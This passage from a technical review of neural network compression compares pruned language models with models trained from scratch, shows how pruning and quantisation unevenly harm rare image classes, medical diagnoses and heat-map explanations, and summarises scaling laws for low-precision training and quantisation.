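| FLAP | Units and heads | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | Layers, units and heads | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | Single weights, fixed pattern | 61.5% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
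| Wanda, unstructured | Single weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | Single weights, fixed pattern | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | Single weights | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

With 50 billion tokens each, the pruned models beat the models trained from scratch in every comparison, by 3.7 to 8.8 points. Models trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens overtook those pruned with Minitron-depth and Minitron-width, but not those pruned with unstructured Wanda or SparseGPT. Xu and colleagues conclude that a pruned model keeps something from the large model that extra data can't replace, but only when pruning removes individual weights.

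The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. FLAP removes whole units, yet it beat its scratch model by 1.4 points, about 1.1 of which come from a single test, BoolQ. SparseGPT with the 2:4 pattern lost to its scratch model even though it removes individual weights. From the sampling errors that Xu and colleagues give for each test, I estimate that the error of a difference between two averages is about 0.6 points, so the 0.9-point lead of unstructured Wanda is only suggestive. They trained each setting once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

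One explanation for why unstructured pruning does better is that a sparse network with a fixed pattern of connections trains badly from random weights, as the lottery-ticket experiments also showed, while a pruned network inherits weights that already work together.

### Removing more than half

Xu and colleagues also pruned more heavily with the two Minitron methods. The table shows how many points higher the pruned model scored than a model trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens.

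| Pruning ratio | Removing layers | Removing units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.7 | +6.4 |
| 62.5% | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| 75% | +0.7 | +5.0 |
| 81.3% | −0.2 | +5.1 |

They summarise this as an advantage that vanishes near 81%, but it vanishes only when layers are removed, probably because so little of the large model is left. At 81.3%, Minitron-depth keeps two of the 32 layers. Judging by the parameter counts, those two layers hold about 0.4 billion of the remaining 1.5 billion weights, and nearly all the rest are in the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. Minitron-width keeps all 32 layers but narrows them from 4,096 units to 1,536, and its advantage does not steadily decline.

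Longer retraining also reduced the advantage. Minitron-depth at 50% led a model trained from scratch on the same number of tokens by 10.9 points at 10 billion tokens, 3.7 at 50 billion and 0.8 at 500 billion.

### Equal tokens are not equal compute

Giving both routes 250 billion tokens does not make them cost the same. The pruning route processes the first 200 billion tokens with the full-size model, which does far more arithmetic per token. Processing 2,048 tokens once takes about 32.9 trillion operations in the full model and 19.1 trillion in the Minitron-width model. Multiplying by billions of tokens gives

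pruning: 200 × 32.9 + 50 × 19.1 = 7,535

scratch: 250 × 19.1 = 4,775

The pruning route therefore uses about 1.6 times as much computation. With that much computation, the scratch model could train on roughly 395 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues had adjusted for this kind of difference with longer runs, but Xu and colleagues matched only the number of tokens.

The adjustment would probably erase some of the remaining advantages of structured pruning. In the FLAP comparison, the model trained from scratch could use about 420 billion tokens with equal computation. It scored 65.1% with 250 billion tokens and 66.9% with 500 billion, compared with 66.5% for the pruned model. In the Sheared LLaMA comparison, the model trained from scratch scored 67.0% with 500 billion tokens, compared with 65.9% for the pruned model.

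Compressing a large model is more attractive if someone else has already trained it. Xu and colleagues also pruned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. After 50 billion tokens of retraining, it scored 70.1% when pruned with Minitron-width and 68.3% with FLAP. Models of the same shapes trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens scored 68.5% and 66.9%, respectively. A company that needs small models in several sizes could also spread the cost of one large model over all of them.

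Xu and colleagues tested only one model family and one source of text. They also left out distillation, which normally follows pruning in Minitron and might have helped the structured methods.

### Finer pruning, less speed

Pruning can remove anything from whole layers to single weights. At the same pruning ratio, removing smaller pieces generally keeps more of what the large model learned. Before retraining, SparseGPT, which removes single weights, scored 65.4%, close to the full model's 68.6%. Minitron-width, which removes larger pieces, scored 33.5%, though retraining restored its score.

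Scattered zeros, however, are hard for a processor to skip, because it multiplies large blocks of numbers at once. Looking up where the nonzero weights are can take more time than skipping the zeros saves. In the 2:4 pattern, exactly two weights in every group of four are used, so a chip designed for it can skip the other two without a search. Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips can do this, but they gain nothing from unstructured sparsity.

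Xu and colleagues measured training speed on Google's TPU v4 chips, which have no special support for sparse weights:

| Method | Pruning ratio | Reduction in operations | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | 50% | 1.9× | 1.9× |
| Minitron-width | 50% | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Wanda and SparseGPT | 50% | 2.0× | 1.0× |
| Minitron-depth | 81.3% | 8.0× | 11.2× |
| Minitron-width | 81.3% | 4.2× | 2.9× |

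Narrow layers run more slowly than their operation counts suggest. A likely reason is that the 32 layers still have to run one after another, whereas the units within a layer run in parallel and already took little time.

These speeds also weaken the case for training a large network and then compressing it. Li and colleagues pruned individual weights, which saves memory but may not make a model faster on ordinary hardware. In the 2026 tests, the most accurate pruned model, made with unstructured Wanda, scored 68.1% but ran no faster than the full model. A Minitron-width model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens scored 67.5% and ran 1.4 times as fast.

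## What does a network lose when it is pruned or quantised?

Most comparisons between pruned networks and networks trained from scratch use average accuracy. Since an average can hide poor results on part of the data, some researchers compare compressed and uncompressed networks class by class and image by image.

### Where the losses fall

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) carried out the founding study of what networks lose in compression, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They used a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a ResNet50 on ImageNet, and a ResNet18 that sorted celebrity photographs from CelebA into blond and dark-haired. They trained 30 networks for each setting, because networks trained in the same way from different random weights disagree on some images even without compression. They pruned gradually during training, removing the smallest weights, and quantised only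 after training, without further training afterwards.

For each class, they subtracted the network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. A statistical test then showed whether this difference had shifted between the 30 uncompressed networks and the 30 compressed ones. A class that lost exactly as much as the average would not count as affected. These are the results for ImageNet:

| Compression | Accuracy | Affected classes (of 1,000) | Affected images (of 50,000) |
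|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 90% sparsity, average accuracy fell by about four points, but accuracy on 637 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was far larger than the typical gain, so the fairly stable average masked large losses in a minority of classes. The smallest counts in the table mean little, because the test has a 5% false-positive rate and about 50 classes would appear affected even if compression had no effect.

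Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation harms classes less unevenly than pruning. Their results support this for networks of similar size, but not for networks of similar accuracy. Pruning 70% of the weights affected about three times as many classes as quantising them to 8 bits, which takes a quarter of the original memory, slightly less than the pruned network. Pruning 30% of the weights gave the same accuracy as fixed-point quantisation and affected fewer classes.

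Evidence from language models also favours quantisation over pruning. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons that found pruning riskier, one for protected groups and one for trustworthiness. It adds that the effect of compression on bias varies with the method and the kind of data.

### Which images change

Hooker and colleagues flagged an image as affected if the most common answer among the 30 uncompressed networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 compressed ones. The method needs no correct labels, so an engineer could apply it to new data. Any two groups of networks would probably differ on some of the flagged images, since storing weights in 16 bits barely changes a network yet still produced 2,019 flags.

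The flagged images were hard even for uncompressed networks, which classified 76.75% of all ImageNet test images correctly but only 39.81% of those flagged at 90% sparsity. To find out why, the researchers asked 85 volunteers, who did not know which images the method had flagged, to describe 1,230 images.

| Volunteers' description | Flagged images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05% | 8.90% |
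| Several objects in the picture | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Class very similar to other classes | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Abstract form, such as a cartoon or sculpture | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Some of the measured loss comes from networks switching between two defensible answers, as when a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle. But compressed networks also changed their answers disproportionately often on images where telling the classes apart requires fine detail, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, and these changes are harder to dismiss.

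### Weaker resistance to noise

Hooker and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on artificially degraded copies of the test images. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by about 4 points on ordinary images and by 4 to 6 points on images with any of nine kinds of degradation, including blur, fog and changed brightness. It fell much further on images with random noise. With impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, accuracy fell from 42.23% to 25.29%, a relative loss of 40%. With shot noise, which resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, it fell from 43.82% to 30.80%.

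At 70% sparsity, the damage was much smaller, with 37.91% accuracy on impulse noise. The researchers also tested on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs chosen because networks usually get them wrong. Pruning 90% of the weights cut accuracy there by 60% in relative terms, but only from 0.89% to 0.36%.

### Rare diseases

Uneven losses matter most when the classes most at risk are important. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned two kinds of medical classifier. One kind was trained on 78,506 chest X-rays with 20 labels. The most common label, "no finding", has 44,625 images, and the rarest, air in the central part of the chest, has 88. The other kind was trained on 21,532 images of skin lesions in eight classes, ranging from 10,944 images of moles to 203 of dermatofibromas,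 which are benign growths.

They trained a ResNet50 and a DenseNet-121 on each dataset and compared four ways of choosing which weights to remove, at every sparsity from 0 to 95% in steps of 5 points, with three runs per setting. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Random pruning is the baseline. SNIP removes the weights whose loss it estimates would change the training loss least. GraSP keeps the weights that best preserve the gradient signal, so that the sparse network can still learn.

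SNIP and GraSP removed weights from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the sparse network then trained on the medical images. Magnitude and random pruning removed weights after the network had trained on the medical images, with no retraining. The methods therefore differ in whether the network trains after pruning as well as in which weights they remove, and the further training probably explains part of SNIP's advantage. As sparsity increased, accuracy declined most gradually overall with SNIP. With GraSP it dropped at once and then declined slowly, and with magnitude pruning it held up until it collapsed at high sparsity.

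With every pruning method, rarer classes generally deteriorated earlier and further. Khalid and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a network ranks images that show a disease above those that do not. For each class, they recorded the sparsity at which this score had first dropped by 20%. Common classes usually reached that point later. Part of the trend may be noise, since the rarest X-ray class has only 55 test images and its score can vary by chance.

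### Explanations that stop working

Doctors often check a medical network with a heat map of the image regions that influenced its answer. Khalid and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, a common way to make these maps, on 500 test images per dataset. Grad-CAM weights each channel of a late layer's activations by its average gradient, which measures how strongly a change in that channel would change the class score.

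Stability was the overlap between the most highlighted fifth of a heat map's pixels before and after pruning. Faithfulness was how far the network's confidence fell as the highlighted regions were masked step by step. Unlike accuracy, neither measure consistently favoured common classes over rare ones. Both depended mainly on the pruning method. SNIP changed the heat maps least, and both SNIP and GraSP kept them fairly faithful even at high sparsity. Magnitude pruning preserved the maps at low sparsity but lost them abruptly at high sparsity, and random pruning lost them almost immediately.

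The gradients suggest why. The table gives the share of near-zero gradients and activations in the ResNet50 at 95% sparsity.

| Method | Training after pruning | Near-zero gradients, X-rays | Near-zero gradients, skin | Near-zero activations, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | – | 29.2% | 27.8% | 58.4% |
| SNIP | Yes | 30.0% | 36.8% | 48.7% |
| GraSP | Yes | 76.3% | 77.5% | 55.7% |
| Magnitude | No | 100.0% | 100.0% | 3.4% |
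| Random | No | 96.5% | 96.2% | 32.1% |

After magnitude pruning, the units in this layer still responded to the image, but small changes in their responses no longer affected the class score, so a heat map built from the gradients of that score is nearly empty. The methods ranked in the same order by gradient loss on DenseNet-121. Only the networks pruned with SNIP and GraSP were trained after pruning, so the table cannot show how much of the difference a short retraining would remove.

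### Capacity that only looks spare

These results suggest that a network may need seemingly spare capacity to recognise rare patterns, such as the crossbar on a seven, and that would be a reason to make its layers wide. This is an inference, since neither study compared networks of different widths, but several of their findings support it.

Khalid and colleagues propose that a network develops several overlapping ways to recognise common diseases, because it sees them often, but fewer ways to recognise rare ones. Removing weights across the whole network would then be more likely to cut a pathway that a rare disease depends on. SNIP and GraSP removed weights before the network learned the diseases, and rare classes still suffered more, so lower capacity seems to make rare classes harder to learn as well as easier to lose.

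On ImageNet, raising sparsity from 30% to 70% lowered average accuracy by only 1.4 points, but the number of affected classes rose from 68 to 372. On CIFAR-10, no more than two of the ten classes were affected at any sparsity. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the pruned network still had enough weights for that simpler task. They also found rare attributes over-represented among the flagged images, and suggest that an uncompressed network uses most of its capacity on such examples.

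Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, may remove detectors for rare patterns. Weight decay shrinks a detector's weights at every training step, but the data can strengthen them only when the pattern appears in a batch, so they may stay small enough to be pruned.

But lost capacity is not always the cause. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) pruned a small convolutional network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, 33 of them attacks. Removing 80% of the weights in every layer cut accuracy from 70.8% to 55.2%. It also halved the macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight, from 0.542 to 0.271. Performance on 17 classes fell sharply. The network still flagged most attacks but often named the wrong one, and it raised false alarms on 82.1% of harmless traffic, up from 32.1%. The pruned version would have scored slightly better than the original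 on a test that measured only attack detection.

The first layer caused most of this. It has 64 filters with three weights each, and uniform pruning left 38 of the 192 weights, which disconnected nearly half the filters from the input. When Biswas left that layer unpruned and pruned the rest as before, the macro-F1 loss shrank from 0.271 to 0.013 and performance fell on only two classes. A fully connected network with a much larger first layer also lost only 0.013, with even fewer weights remaining in total.

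Much of the information had also survived in the damaged network. Its batch normalisation layers use averages stored during training, and those for a few first-layer channels had become wrong. Recomputing them from unlabelled data, without changing any weights, reduced the drop in macro-F1 to 0.039.

A wider first layer helped only partly. Under the same uniform pruning, the macro-F1 loss was 0.436 with 32 filters, 0.271 with 64 and 0.191 with 128. If pruning removes 80% of the weights roughly at random, a three-weight filter has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of keeping at least one weight, however wide the layer is. Pruning the whole network with a single threshold on weight size avoided the problem, because it kept 71% of the first layer's weights and removed more from the large layers. Some of the loss that studies attribute to lost capacity may therefore come from removing the same share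 of every layer.

### More training data, less room for quantisation

Quantisation affects every weight at once, and the harm depends on how the model was trained. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters, on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They quantised the weights after training and measured the increase in loss. For models trained in 16-bit precision, the increase followed

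added loss = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight after quantisation, and C a constant. More training data raises the added loss, more parameters lower it, and each bit removed multiplies it by the same factor.

| Change, with everything else fixed | Effect on the added loss |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training data | 3.2 times as large |
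| Ten times the parameters | 2.2 times smaller |
| Ten times both | 1.5 times as large |
| One bit fewer per weight | 5.4 times as large |

The amount of training data per parameter varies widely between models. Kumar and colleagues cite about 20 tokens per parameter as giving the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but put Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model at about 2,000. Developers accept the extra training compute because a small model takes less compute to run. By the fitted formula, raising the ratio from 20 to 2,000 at a fixed model size makes the loss added by quantisation about 10 times as large, and cancelling that increase would take about 1.4 more bits per weight.

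One intuition is that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. More formal explanations, such as the loss becoming steeper around the trained weights as training goes on, are speculative. A model trained on little data per parameter has more spare capacity in its weights, which fits the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that large language models lose less than small ones when their weights are stored in 4 bits.

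Training on more data can make a quantised model worse. The loss before quantisation includes a term proportional to 1/D^0.50, where D is the amount of training data, while the loss added by quantisation grows as D^0.51. Beyond the amount of data at which these two effects balance, further training raises the quantised model's loss. Each extra bit of precision multiplies that amount by about 5.4. At 8 bits it is far larger than any realistic dataset, but for models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per parameter, Kumar and colleagues found the harm noticeable at around 5 bits and dominant below that.

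They found the same trend with two other quantisation methods, but warn that the constants depend on the architecture and the data. So the trends are more reliable than the exact factors. The law also predicts an average over all text, so it cannot show whether quantisation harms rare words or unusual subjects more than common ones.

### Training with rounded weights

One way to reduce the loss from quantisation is to train the model with rounding from the start. Quantisation-aware training rounds the weights each time the network computes its output, and applies the updates to a full-precision copy. The weights adapt to the rounding, but training doesn't take any less compute. Low-precision training also rounds the other numbers in the calculation, which reduces the compute needed on hardware that supports it. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained in lower precision lost less when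 quantised further, because training had already exposed the weights to similar errors.

In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how to use a fixed amount of memory, with quantisation-aware training from step 1,000 onwards. They count a weight with P bits as 1 − e^(−P/3.32) of a full-precision weight. Including the scale factors stored beside the weights, their 4-bit format uses 4.25 bits per weight and their 1-bit format uses 1.25, so a 4-bit weight counts as 0.72 of a full-precision weight and a 1-bit weight as 0.31. The memory of a 16-bit model with 4 billion parameters can hold about 12 billion 4-bit weights or 31 billion 1-bit weights, which by this measure are equivalent to 8.7 billion and 9.7 billion full-precision weights.

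All three models were trained on 150 billion tokens. The two quantised models beat the 16-bit one on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are shown here, with the speed of generating text for a single user.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Programming (HumanEval) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, 16-bit | 33.21% | 27.90% | 50.16% | 12.80% | 88.8 |
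| 12 billion weights, 4-bit | 50.86% | 48.52% | 55.41% | 15.24% | 79.3 |
| 31 billion weights, 1-bit | 51.61% | 45.26% | 54.70% | 18.29% | 60.7 |

This is good evidence for using many coarse weights rather than a few precise ones when memory is the limit. But training still used 16-bit arithmetic, so the 31-billion-parameter model needed roughly eight times as much computation per token as the 4-billion one. Quantised weights speed up text generation only when the computer serves few users at once. With 256 simultaneous requests, Maskey and colleagues measured no speedup, though the saving in memory remained.

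### How far low-precision training can go

*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* trained 366 models and fitted a penalty for training at low precision, which also grows with the amount of training data and shrinks with model size.

The paper (2025) estimates that, for a model with 1 billion parameters, more data starts to do harm at 1,730 trillion tokens for 16-bit training, 27 trillion for 8-bit and 0.4 trillion for 4-bit. The 4-bit limit equals 400 tokens per parameter, well within the range that developers of small models use.

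Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, trained a language model with 430 million parameters on 12.8 billion tokens. It reached a loss of 3.245 in 16-bit precision and 3.280 with the best current 4-bit recipe, about 1% higher. Most of the gap came from the forward pass, which computes the network's output. Rounding only the backward pass, which computes the gradients, raised the loss by 0.32% to 0.72%.

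Some of this error may remain however long training lasts. Kim and colleagues give an example with a single weight w whose ideal value is ¼, so the loss is (w − ¼)². The network rounds w to a whole number before each calculation. If w starts at ½, it rounds up to 1, and the gradient step lowers w by 1.5 times the step size. Then w rounds to 0, and each of the next three steps raises it by 0.5 times the step size, which brings it back to ½. The rounded weight repeats 1, 0, 0, 0 forever. The best whole number, 0, gives a loss of 1/16, but the average loss over the cycle is 3/16, and a smaller step size does not change that average.

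They therefore added a constant error to the usual formula for each kind of rounding. This predicted the loss of larger models and longer runs more accurately than an earlier formula without the constants. In the formula of Kumar and colleagues, the best training precision stays at 7 to 8 bits whatever the budget, as long as the designer can choose model size and data freely. With a constant error, the best precision rises with the budget, because more data and parameters reduce every other part of the loss.

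Kim and colleagues predict that, if 4-bit arithmetic runs three times as fast as 16-bit, the forward pass should move from 4 to 8 bits at about 10²⁰ operations and the backward pass at about 5 × 10²². Their largest run used about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, so the backward-pass figure is an extrapolation to about 250 times as many.
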